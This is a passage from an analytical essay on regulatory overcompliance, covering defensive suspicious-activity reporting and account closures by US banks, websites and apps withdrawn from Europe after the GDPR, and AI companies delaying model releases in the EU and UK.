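| $50 | $600 | $44,600 |
| $100, with a $50 fee added | $1,200 | $89,200 |
| $5, if software does most of the work | $60 | $4,460 |

A reporting fee allows larger fines without leading banks to report too much. In the model, a high enough fee always makes selective reporting possible, even when monitoring is expensive. Cheaper reporting has the opposite effect, and Takáts warned that new technology might make a fee necessary. The form he was writing about took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours to complete. In *More SARs, not better ones* (Butler, 2026), Richards expects AI agents that draft reports to produce more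 of them "and not necessarily better" ones. The same reasoning would apply to other reporting duties, including rules that require AI companies to report incidents.

Lowering fines is riskier than Takáts's model implies. He argues that a government unsure of the right level should err on the low side, because no reporting is better than useless reporting. But his model holds the amount of laundering fixed. Criminals would presumably launder more through banks that stopped watching, which would weaken the case for erring low. A regulator also can't observe the prior or the precision of a bank's signal, so it can't easily tell whether its fines are above or below the right range.

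### Better evidence from Italy

Economists at the Bank of Italy and Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the country's suspicious transaction reports, were able to test part of this. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, had data that Takáts lacked, because the unit's analysts rate how useful each report is.

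The economists compared reports from banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013, before and after the visit, with those from similar banks that had no inspection. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports, and the chance that a bank filed any report at all in a quarter rose by about 8 percentage points. Nearly all the change came from banks where the inspectors took some action afterwards, such as a reprimand or a fine.

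Reports that the analysts rated highly rose about as much as those they rated poorly, and the share of good ones didn't change by a statistically significant amount. If banks had been crying wolf, most of the additional reports would have been poor. By the banks' own ratings, however, high-risk reports rose by 17% and low-risk reports by 7%. The economists suggest that the banks may have become better at spotting risk, or may have wanted to look as if they had.

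This is the strongest evidence available against the idea that pressure on banks always dilutes their reports. But supervisors don't choose banks to inspect at random, and matching inspected banks with similar ones accounts only for differences recorded in the data. Two supervisors were also, in effect, evaluating their own inspections, although an academic journal later published the work as *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024).

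The result is also consistent with the model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting only up to a point. Italian banks that had been reporting too little may have moved into the useful range. Testing whether such a point exists would require finding banks that already report a great deal and then face sharply higher fines.

Unger and van Waarden (2009), as summarised by Gara and colleagues, compared the Netherlands and the US after both replaced fixed reporting rules with a duty to judge risk. Dutch reports became more informative, while the US only got more reports. They linked the difference to enforcement style, because Dutch supervisors relied more on educating banks and American ones more on harsh penalties. This explanation is plausible, but the two countries differ in many other ways that could also account for the result.

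### Nearly five million reports a year

The number of suspicious activity reports has kept growing since Takáts wrote. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for the year to September 2022, then 4.6 million, 4.7 million and 4.8 million for the following years. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, counts 4.1 million for the calendar year 2025, including 2.2 million from banks and credit unions. That was 8% more than in 2024.

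The two totals differ mainly because FinCEN's online data, as Simons explains, count only original reports. The annual totals also include corrections and follow-up reports on the same customer, which add about a fifth.

Fines have grown much faster than reports. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in fines in fiscal 2025, nearly all on TD Bank, compared with $35 million in 2004 for neglected reports. But defensive filing is only one reason for the growth in filings. Fraud has grown too, and banks have good reason to report it. Reports of check fraud rose from about 350,000 in 2021 to 682,000 in 2024 as gangs stole checks from mailboxes. Reports of financial abuse of elderly people more than doubled, from 72,000 in 2021 to 160,000 in 2023.

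A few big banks also dominate the totals. Butler cites FinCEN data from 2019 in which the four largest filers sent more reports in a day than 80% of other banks sent in ten years. A typical community bank files less than one a week. A change in national filings can therefore result from one or two compliance departments changing their policy.

Whether the reports are useful depends on how investigators use them. Simons writes that only a few thousand a year lead directly to legal action, which is fewer than one in a thousand. If the reports serve only as tips, the system looks very wasteful.

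Most investigators, though, seem to use the database to look up information for existing cases. FinCEN counted nearly 64 million searches in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, searched it in 94% of their cases. About 89% of the cases they recommended for prosecution involved someone named in at least one bank report of any kind, but only 12% of their new investigations started from one. At the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), 39% of active investigations into complex financial crime and 48% of those into organised drug crime had links to suspicious activity or cash reports.

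These numbers show that investigators use the reports, but they don't measure how much difference the reports make. Banks sometimes file a report because the police have already asked about the customer. FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of the database, and around 90% found the information valuable. But FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful, and people who find the database useless may not have answered.

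The way investigators search also weakens Takáts's argument. In his model, needless reports hide the useful ones because the government has to decide which reports to follow up. But an investigator who searches a database for a suspect's name isn't slowed down much by reports about other people. For these searches, the harm of overreporting is mostly the banks' expense and the lost privacy of the customers they name. Needless reports are still a problem in the smaller number of cases that start from a report, where a bank tells the police something they had no other way of knowing.

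### Closing accounts instead

After filing a report, a bank still faces risk, has to keep watching the customer and may have to file again. Closing the account ends all of this.

De-risking means dropping or refusing a whole category of customers without judging them one by one. By contrast, a bank that investigates a customer, finds repeated signs of laundering and closes the account is doing roughly what lawmakers wanted. The usual targets of de-risking are money-transfer firms that migrants use to send money home, charities that work in war zones, and foreign banks that need an account at a larger bank (a correspondent account) to make payments in dollars. De-risking produces false positives, because most money-transfer firms and charities are honest.

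Banks often reply that these customers weren't worth keeping. Suppose a money-transfer firm pays its bank $20,000 a year in fees. Ordinary service costs the bank $8,000, and monitoring the thousands of payments through the account costs another $15,000. The bank loses $3,000 a year, even if it is never fined, so it closes the account. The bank is right that the account was unprofitable, but it would have made $12,000 a year without the duty to monitor.

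The US Treasury's 2023 *De-Risking Strategy* largely supported the banks' position, finding that profitability was the main factor in their decisions. But it counted the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules among the things that affect profitability, so the rules may still have contributed to those decisions.

In a 2018 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money laundering risk. A similar share had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because such customers drew more attention from regulators. The second finding is better evidence of defensive behaviour, because some of the closures for laundering risk were justified. The GAO also found that counties with more laundering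 risk were more likely to lose bank branches. Urban and richer counties were also more likely to lose them, which suggests that ordinary commercial reasons mattered too.

Using payment records, Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020) found in *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, that the number of banks providing correspondent services to foreign banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. The decline was steeper in countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money. Part of it may just be banks merging their payment business into fewer relationships.

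*Broken Relationships* by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) measures the harm most clearly. It uses confidential information on correspondent relationships in emerging Europe that ended because of stricter enforcement against financial crime, which largely answers the objection that the relationships were ending anyway. When a local bank lost its correspondent because the correspondent had decided that the region wasn't worth the risk, the companies that banked with the local bank exported less or stopped exporting, though they had done nothing suspicious themselves. They made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, and their total sales and employment fell.

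In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, reported on a survey of American charities working abroad. About two-thirds had trouble with their banks, most commonly delayed transfers, while only around 6% had lost an account. Counts of account closures would miss these delays, which can be serious when the money is for food or medical supplies.

### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

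In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to four questions about suspicious activity reports. The answers changed no rules. In each one, the agencies told banks that they did not have to do something many were doing.

- Cash transactions near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a report. The bank needs some reason to think that the customer is avoiding the cash rule.
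- A bank does not have to carry out a separate review of a customer after reporting them, to see if the suspicious activity has continued.
- It does not have to file a follow-up report every 90 days.
- It does not have to write down why it decided not to file.

FinCEN traces the 90-day rule to a newsletter from October 2000, which offered it as a "general rule of thumb". Over the years, banks and others came to treat it as an obligation, although the law had not changed. The follow-up reviews clearly went beyond what the law required, but the government had caused some of this overcompliance by issuing guidance that banks did not dare to ignore.

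The answer about written explanations matters most for the economics. John Hurley, a Treasury undersecretary, acknowledged the industry's complaint that examiners expected an "increasingly onerous level of documentation" for decisions not to file, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. A bank that must explain each decision not to report has one more reason to report. In the worked example, if an explanation costs $30 and a report costs $50, filing costs only $20 more than not filing. The bank would then report everything once the expected fine passed about $17,800, instead of $44,600. Removing the paperwork has the same effect on the bank's choice as a $30 fee on each report, at no cost to the bank.

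Banks might not change their practices in response to FinCEN's answers. *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, still calls it prudent to document a decision not to file. Davis Polk noted that nobody yet knew how examiners would apply the answers, and that regulators would have to revise the examiners' manual. Norton Rose Fulbright was more encouraging and advised banks to check whether their software treated every transaction near $10,000 as suspicious.

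FinCEN went further on 7 April 2026 with a proposed rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to FinCEN's summary (2026), a bank that has properly set up its programme would face certain enforcement actions only for the most serious failures in running it. Bank regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking such action. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can catch every illicit payment.

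This comes close to the safe harbour that Takáts proposed 20 years earlier, but it depends on examiners and banks agreeing on what "properly" and "most serious" mean. It also doesn't change the duty to file. The consultancy K2 Integrity lists changes to suspicious activity reports among the reforms that the proposal doesn't cover. The rule was still not final as of 10 September 2026, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), and FinCEN has proposed that the rule take effect 12 months after it becomes final.

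The main change on account closures so far is a joint statement from September 2026 on what banks may tell customers. Because reports are confidential, banks have often said nothing about why they froze or closed an account. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains that banks may discuss suspicious or possibly fraudulent activity with the customer, as long as they don't reveal whether they filed a report. The statement followed complaints from banks and an August 2025 executive order against closing accounts for political, social or religious reasons. It gives customers a better chance of clearing up a misunderstanding before they lose an account, but it does little for a money-transfer firm that loses its account because of the type of business it is.

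The filing figures don't yet show any effect. The government's fiscal year 2025 ended nine days before regulators published their answers, and Butler describes a steady flow of reports through every month of calendar 2025. She also points out that the published monthly counts exclude follow-up reports, so filing fewer of them won't lower those counts. FinCEN's annual totals seem to include them, so the total for the year to September 2026 is the first that could show a drop. Even then, a fall in follow-up reports would not show whether banks had become more selective about whom they report initially.

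There is even less data on account closures. FinCEN counts reports every year, but US regulators don't appear to regularly publish how many accounts banks close or refuse to open, or why.

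## Apps and websites withdrawn when the GDPR took effect

When the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, some American newspapers stopped serving European readers altogether, because serving them earned little and carried a legal risk. Banks drop money-transfer firms for much the same reasons. In the same year, about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store disappeared, and researchers disagree about whether the GDPR was the reason.

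### What the law required

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms two years to prepare. It also covers firms outside Europe if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Its definition of personal data includes email addresses, locations and the identifiers stored in web cookies.

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a free torch app and earns a little money by adding an advertising company's code, which collects data from users' phones. Krämer (2024) explains in *The death of privacy policies* that the law usually holds the developer responsible for this, not the app store. The developer must tell users who is collecting the data, why, on what legal ground and for how long. If that ground is consent, users must give it freely and know what they are agreeing to. Users can also ask to see, correct or delete their data. A foreign news site that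 tracks European readers for its advertisers has the same duties.

The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a firm's annual worldwide revenue, whichever is larger, so a hobbyist faces the same ceiling as a company with €500 million in revenue. Actual fines are usually far lower. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 1,054 fines by April 2022, worth more than €1.6 billion in total, including €225 million for WhatsApp.

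### News sites that shut out Europe

Thurman, Sly and colleagues (2022), in *Forbidden fruit or soured grapes*, used a list, compiled by Joseph O'Connor, of 1,129 websites that blocked European visitors soon after the GDPR took effect. About ten weeks after the law took effect, 36 of 112 newspapers on another list were blocking European visitors, and Nieman Lab's *More than 1,000 U.S. News Sites Are Still Unavailable in Europe* reported that about a third of the 100 largest American newspapers were doing so.

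Outside the news business, blocking seems to have been rarer. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) tested popular websites from several countries and found 74 that loaded in three European locations before 25 May and failed in all three afterwards. Some may have failed for unrelated reasons. Seven returned the error code for "unavailable for legal reasons", and all seven were local American news sites.

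Whether a newspaper blocked access from Europe depended more on its owner than on its size. Every paper owned by Tribune Publishing, New Media Investment Group and Lee Enterprises blocked European readers, while those owned by McClatchy and Advance Publications did not. All these companies faced the same law, so the law alone cannot explain their different choices. Lee called its European traffic "de minimis", meaning too small to matter. The publisher of the entertainment site Topix said Europe wasn't a big enough market to justify unknown risks.

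Withdrawing from Europe probably cost a local American paper almost nothing. Comscore, which measures web audiences, tracks about 55,000 people in the UK, and too few of them read Alabama's *Tuscaloosa News* for it to report a figure. Even a small chance of a fine, or a modest lawyer's bill, could therefore be reason enough to withdraw.

The larger papers had more to lose. Advertisers pay more for readers they can track, and Digiday's *US sites continue to block European visitors post-GDPR* explains that the law required publishers to get consent before collecting data for that purpose. The *Los Angeles Times* told blocked visitors that it was still looking for technical solutions. The technology writer Rob Pegoraro was unsympathetic in Gateway Journalism Review, pointing out that publishers had known about the rules since 2016 and that most had complied in time.

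Instead of withdrawing, *USA Today* sent Europeans to a plain version of its site with most of the tracking scripts and advertisements removed. This kept the news available but presumably earned very little.

Thurman and his colleagues measured how these choices affected readership at four sites that eventually restored full access. For each of these sites, and for similar American sites that never restricted anyone, they divided the number of British visitors each month by the number of Canadian visitors. The UK was still applying the GDPR, so its readers lost access along with the rest of Europe, while Canadians had access throughout.

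| Site | Restriction | British visitors during it | British visitors after it ended | Same change at similar unrestricted sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Los Angeles Times* | Blocked for 7 months | −82% | −55% | −11% to −29% |
| *Us Weekly* | Blocked for about 18 months | −96% | −44% | −11% to −64% |
| *Chicago Tribune* | Blocked for 22–23 months | −89% | −61% | −17% to −46% |
| *USA Today* | Plain version for 28 months | −59% | −57% | −12% to −46% |

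*All changes are relative to the ten months before the restriction, after adjusting for Canadian visitors. Visits to a "not available" page still counted, which is why the figures never reach −100%.*

The newspapers lost more than half their British visitors, and the loss lasted at least until the data ended in July 2021. Falling interest in American news explains part of this. At the *Chicago Tribune*, it could account for between 28% (17 ÷ 61) and 75% (46 ÷ 61) of the loss, depending on which unrestricted paper is the better comparison. The *Us Weekly* result is inconclusive because two of its three comparison sites lost more visitors than it did.

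The comparison is a good one, but it measures the consequences of blocking without testing the assumed reason for it. It also covers only titles that reopened and were big enough for Comscore to measure, so it can't show how common reopening was.

On the GDPR's first anniversary, 42% of American news sites were still blocked in Europe and another 9% offered a limited version, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Over 40 per cent of US news sites are still blocked* (2019). The figures came from a site that reviews VPN services, which people use to get around such blocks. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, so the number of sites still blocking Europe today is unknown.

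Many other sites did too little to comply. *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR* (2019) found that 52% of the top American sites and 84% of the top Chinese ones showed European visitors no cookie notice. Some may not have needed one, but probably most did.

### A million missing apps

Janßen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. Google publishes no full catalogue, so they started with a partial list and added the "similar apps" that Google suggested for each app until the list stopped growing. They repeated the search every quarter.

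The store grew from 2.1 million apps in 2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then lost almost a million, or about 32%, by the end of 2018. Around 100,000 apps left each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 left in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

The economists attribute the exits to the GDPR, partly because of their timing and partly because of which apps left. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, 29.7% were gone within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. Apps that left had also had fewer updates, which would fit developers who didn't think compliance was worth the work.

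The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little. The economists worry more about the apps that developers never launched. New launches fell by 47.2% after the law took effect. To avoid mistaking slow detection of new apps for a fall in launches, they compared how many apps from each quarter they had found after the same length of time.

Whether the fall in new apps matters depends on how well developers can predict success. Suppose developers launch 100 apps and ten become popular. If they knew in advance which ten, a costly law would deter only the launches that were going to fail. If nobody knew, halving the launches would also halve the number of popular apps. The data look closer to the second case. The number of new apps reaching 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number reaching 100,000 fell by 40%.

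### What consumers might have lost

To estimate the loss to consumers, the economists used a standard model of choice between similar products. In it, the benefit to consumers is proportional to

ln(1 + D^(1−σ))

where D adds up the appeal of all the available apps, and σ measures how easily one app replaces another. At σ = 1 apps are perfect substitutes, and losing some of them costs users almost nothing. The economists estimated σ at 0.36.

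If 47.2% of apps disappear at random, D falls to 52.8% of its old value, and D^(1−σ) falls to about 0.528^0.64, or 66%, of its old value. The logarithm makes the loss slightly smaller, and the economists' full calculation puts it at 32%. If σ were 0.75, the loss would be about 13%.

The 32% estimate also assumes that developers cannot predict success at all. The slightly smaller fall in popular apps suggests that they can, a little. When the economists allowed for this, the estimated loss fell to 17.5%, which seems the better figure. Both figures describe the long run, when every app launched before the law has gone and launches have stayed 47% lower.

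The economists also put the loss at about $29 per user a year, against a privacy gain worth $1 to $11, but this comparison is much weaker. They say they lack confidence in the price estimate behind the $29 figure, and the privacy gain rests on two earlier studies of what people would pay to avoid intrusive permissions.

Their October 2019 survey of about 650 German developers found less withdrawal. Because of the GDPR, 13.7% had temporarily removed at least one app, 6.5% had permanently deleted one, and 8.6% had decided not to launch an app they had prepared. One reported removing several small apps "to minimize the risk" in an unclear legal situation, which is a clear example of defensive withdrawal. These figures are probably too low, because developers who had left the business altogether were unlikely to answer, but they are far below a third.

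### The Oxford reply

In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022), the Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns argued that the economists had mostly measured Google's cleanup of its own app store.

The number of apps in Apple's App Store, which was also subject to the GDPR, fell only slightly in the quarter after the law took effect, from 2.03 million to 1.96 million. It had been declining since 2016.

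By daily counts, about 45% of the fall in Play Store apps also came before the GDPR applied. The store lost 116,654 apps on 29 March 2018 and another half a million by the end of April. The number then held steady until 19 May and fell by a further 750,000 by October. The economists' quarterly data can't separate the March drop from what happened in late May.

Google was also removing apps. It had announced in 2017 that it would act against apps without a privacy policy, and its software was getting better at spotting copies of other apps. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and Kollnig and Binns say that it then removed apps that missed the deadline. The deadline is a poor explanation for the decline, because the articles they cite describe a requirement for new and updated apps from late 2018, after most of the decline had happened.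 The action on privacy policies and the detection of copies fit better, though neither explains why so many apps vanished on one day in March.

One of the economists' own checks also suggests that Google may have removed the apps. They searched the store from the US and several other countries and found that the missing apps were gone there too. A developer worried only about European law could have withdrawn an app in Europe and kept it elsewhere, as the newspapers did. Exit rates were also similar for developers in the EU (42%) and in six other countries (38% to 50%). The economists read this as a sign that the law affected the whole world, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would produce the same pattern.

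The two explanations can overlap. Krämer notes that both stores require developers to obey the law wherever they distribute an app, and can remove apps that break the rules. If Google tightened its enforcement because of the GDPR, the law indirectly caused some of the removals. No public record shows why each app left, and Kollnig and Binns concluded that only Google's data could settle the question.

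### The economists' answer

The working paper had already said that Google's known policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), a podcast from a month after the Oxford reply, co-author Joel Waldfogel accepted that Google's clean-up had caused some of the earlier exit. He said the exits weren't very important, since few people used those apps, and that the fall in launches mattered more.

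App launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, from roughly 200,000 a quarter to 100,000. This drop is the strongest reason to think that the GDPR affected apps, because Google's clean-up can't explain it.

The evidence is still not conclusive. App launches began to fall on both stores before the law took effect, and the economists attribute this to developers anticipating it. But they also counted posts on developer forums and found that developers hardly discussed the GDPR until the start of 2018. Apple's total had been shrinking since 2016, so the app business may simply have been maturing.

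The study doesn't seem to have been published in a journal, and the website of Kesler, one of its co-authors, still lists it as a working paper. No later study appears to have compared apps under the GDPR with a group outside it, which the economists say is hard because almost any app might have a European user. A later study by Kesler gives a rough benchmark for how often apps ordinarily leave. According to PPC Land, about 44% of a group of Apple apps left within four years, or around 13% a year. The losses on Google Play in 2018 were therefore unusual, though this comparison doesn't show what caused them.

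### Reporting every data breach

The GDPR also led firms to report too many data breaches. A firm that loses personal data, or lets outsiders see it, must tell its regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. Press summaries often left out these limits. Thurman and colleagues quote one in which the BBC said firms must tell all affected users about any breach.

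Like American banks, firms are penalised for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly. The fine can reach €10 million or 2% of a firm's revenue, whereas a needless report brings only paperwork and some unwelcome attention.

In September 2018, within four months of the GDPR taking effect, James Dipple-Johnstone, deputy commissioner of Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, said in a speech that the regulator's breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. He said some firms were over-reporting to manage their own risk or because they thought they had to report everything.

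The office received about 14,000 breach reports in the law's first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. Few firms had a duty to report before, so most of that rise isn't evidence of overcompliance. Of the roughly 12,000 cases the office closed, about 17.5% required the firm to do anything more, and fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or a formal improvement plan. A firm may have to report a serious breach that it has already handled well, so these figures don't show that the other reports were needless. The calls are better evidence of overcompliance, and they suggest a simple remedy, because a short conversation was enough to stop many unnecessary reports.

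In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that firms should report a breach to the regulator only when the risk is high, and should have 96 hours to do it.

### Which withdrawals were overcompliance?

The GDPR did not require any newspaper to block readers in Europe. It may not even have applied to some of them, because a website doesn't fall under the law just because Europeans can open it. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave the example of an American tourist using a news app in Europe. If the app is aimed only at the US market, the GDPR does not cover the data it collects. A small-town paper that didn't track its readers but still blocked Europe was overcomplying.

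Most of the papers that blocked European readers probably did track their readers for advertisers, which can count as monitoring people in Europe, so they withdrew from a market where the law did apply. But their business didn't depend on anything the GDPR forbade, since it allows tracking with consent, and most of their competitors stayed. Lee left because Europe was worth too little to justify the effort.

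Whether an app's disappearance was a success for the law depends on what the app did with its users' data. The law forbade secretly selling data without consent, so the loss of apps that did this is a success. The higher exit rate among apps with sensitive permissions suggests that some of the missing million were of this kind. But 15.6% of apps without such permissions also left within a quarter, roughly four times the usual rate for the whole store. Some of their developers may have feared a law that barely affected them, and others may have used advertising code that needs no sensitive permission. Google may have removed many of the rest.

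There is good evidence that the GDPR caused the news sites to withdraw, because they gave it as their reason and blocked only European visitors. There is moderate evidence that it reduced app launches and weak evidence that it caused existing apps to leave.

The harm is harder to weigh. European readers lost news that few of them read, and the publishers lost much of their small European audience. App users lost little from the withdrawals and perhaps more from apps that were never launched. The gain in privacy looks small. The share of apps in use that asked for sensitive permissions, weighted by usage, fell from 75% to 71%. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little change in how many contained code that lets other companies track users.

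## AI models released late or not at all in Europe

The GDPR also governs how AI companies may use personal data, and some have made Europeans wait for new models, as the American newspapers did for their websites. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation, counts how often this happened.

The researchers listed 375 releases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, and counted models that came late together with models that never came. For each late or missing model, they used public sources to judge the most likely main cause, but accepted that there could be others.

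| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases late or missing, all four companies | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| Releases late or missing, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days | none |

*The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.*

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counts 68 delays and non-releases in total. That is roughly the sum of the EU and UK counts, so a model that came late to both places probably counts twice. The paper attributes 56 of the 68 (82%) mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The remaining three are unexplained.

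The 71-day wait was for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. The model led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking that combines models' scores on many tests. Only the web app came late. Developers in the EU could build the model into their own software through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans. This suggests that the obstacle was offering a service directly to consumers rather than the model itself.

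Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The researchers suggest this was because the companies had turned from research groups into businesses with compliance departments and a reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had explained how data protection law applies to these models.

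Europeans still could not get every model. Companies gave some, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations, and a US export order made Anthropic withdraw others. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU waited three months. The GovAI researchers think American national security policy may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

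### Why data protection law, and not the AI Act

A language model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it about identifiable people. Under the GDPR a company needs a legal ground to use that text, even if those people published it themselves. Nobody can collect consent from everyone mentioned on the web, so AI companies usually rely on legitimate interests, the same ground that the Bavarian regulator thought would cover doorbell names. The company must then weigh its interests against those of the people concerned and let them object. It can easily leave out someone's posts before training, but removing their influence from a trained model is very hard, so it needs to know before training whether its plan is lawful.

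The researchers found that training on personal data was the main difficulty, and that images, audio and live video faced greater barriers than text. Part of the reason is probably that faces and voices identify people more directly than most writing does.

Britain kept almost the same data protection law when it left the EU, but fewer models were released late there than in the EU. The researchers attribute the gap to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower answers about how the law applies to language models. If they are right, getting regulators to answer sooner might shorten delays more than rewriting the GDPR would.

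*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data, began in August 2025, so they overlap with only ten of the study's 96 months. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. The result therefore describes how companies behave when they have new duties but face no penalty yet. The paper warns that enforcement could still create barriers.

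The first sign from the enforcement period is that companies are doing too little to comply. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reported in August 2026 that some companies had published no training-data summary and that others had put theirs where hardly anyone would find it. Publishing a summary costs far less than giving up the European market, so this duty seems unlikely to drive models out of Europe.

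The case against the GDPR is stronger, but it has weaknesses. The data begin in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, so they include no earlier period for comparison. All four companies are American, and a company may launch at home first for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. The causes are also taken from public sources, often the companies' own explanations, so the figure of 56 may be too high. The British comparison is better evidence because it doesn't depend on stated reasons.

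### Meta's training pause and its image models

Meta had the highest rate of late and missing releases, and its dealings with the Irish regulator show how a delay begins and ends.

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. It announced the plan in May and sent users more than two billion notifications with a way to opt out. Training was to start in June. The privacy group noyb objected that Meta was not asking for consent and called on regulators in 11 countries to act, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024).

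Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta paused the training. Some reports called this an order, but the commission's *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) only "welcomes the decision by Meta". Even so, a company will not lightly refuse a request from a regulator that can fine it.

Meta then held back two products that the regulator's public statements do not mention. One was Meta AI, its chatbot for WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Meta said that without local information Europeans would get only "a second-rate experience", as quoted in Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash*. The other was its next Llama model, which could handle images, video and sound as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported in July that Meta would keep this model and its successors out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the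 European regulatory environment". Meta would still release a larger text-only model in the EU, and Britain would get the image-capable model too. Meta had also paused to answer the British regulator's questions, but it told Axios that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret existing law.

The training pause ended after regulators agreed on an answer. In September 2024, three months into the pause, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion. The board responded that December with general criteria for judging AI models. Meta and the regulators spent the next five months working out how the opinion applied to this case. Meta revised its plans, the regulators commented, and Meta scheduled training for 27 May 2025, more than 11 months after the pause began.

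The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the measures Meta added after the pause: an objection form that works inside the apps, a longer notice period, clearer notices, and filters on both the training data and the model's answers. Meta also had to report later on how well these measures worked. The pause was not overcompliance, because the regulator had asked for it and it led to a plan that protected users better.

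Meta's chatbot is a less clear case. *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced in March that the chatbot was coming to 41 European countries, about 18 months after its American launch, and blamed a "complex regulatory system" for the wait. But the chatbot arrived two months before Meta began to train on European posts, so Meta could evidently offer it without the local data it had called necessary for a good one.

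Meta never made its image-capable models freely available in the EU. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence from anyone who lives in the EU and any company with its principal place of business there. In August 2026, more than a year after Meta had planned to start training on European posts, its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still listed this restriction for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

The Llama 4 restriction has large exceptions. People in the EU may use products that contain the models, and companies based outside the EU may sell those products there. An American company may even have its Berlin office build an app with the models, though a start-up based in Berlin may not.

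The restriction does little for Europeans' privacy. If Meta unlawfully trained the models on somebody's photographs, barring a Berlin start-up from using the models doesn't undo that, and Berliners can still send their own pictures to a Boston app built on them. The restriction does let Meta avoid licensing the models directly to anyone in the EU, which a cautious lawyer might want. But it goes beyond anything the regulator has said publicly, and it stops European developers from using the models.

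### Features that a count of models misses

A study that covers only language models leaves out many of the delays that Europeans notice. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora launched in late 2024, but not in the EU or the UK. Jackson (2025) reported in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the US, and at first only in eight member states.

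Apple, which is not among the four companies in the GovAI study, blames a different law for its delays: the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest technology platforms. Among other things, the Act requires Apple to let rival services work with its devices much as its own do. Apple argues that giving other companies' assistants deep access to a phone would put users' privacy and security at risk. It held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024 for this reason, and released them on iPhones there in spring 2025.

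Another delay came in June 2026, when Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that the new version of its voice assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, though Mac and Vision Pro users there would get it. The Act's duties cover Apple's phone and tablet software but not its Mac software. Apple withheld Siri AI only where the Act applied, which is good evidence that the Act caused the delay.

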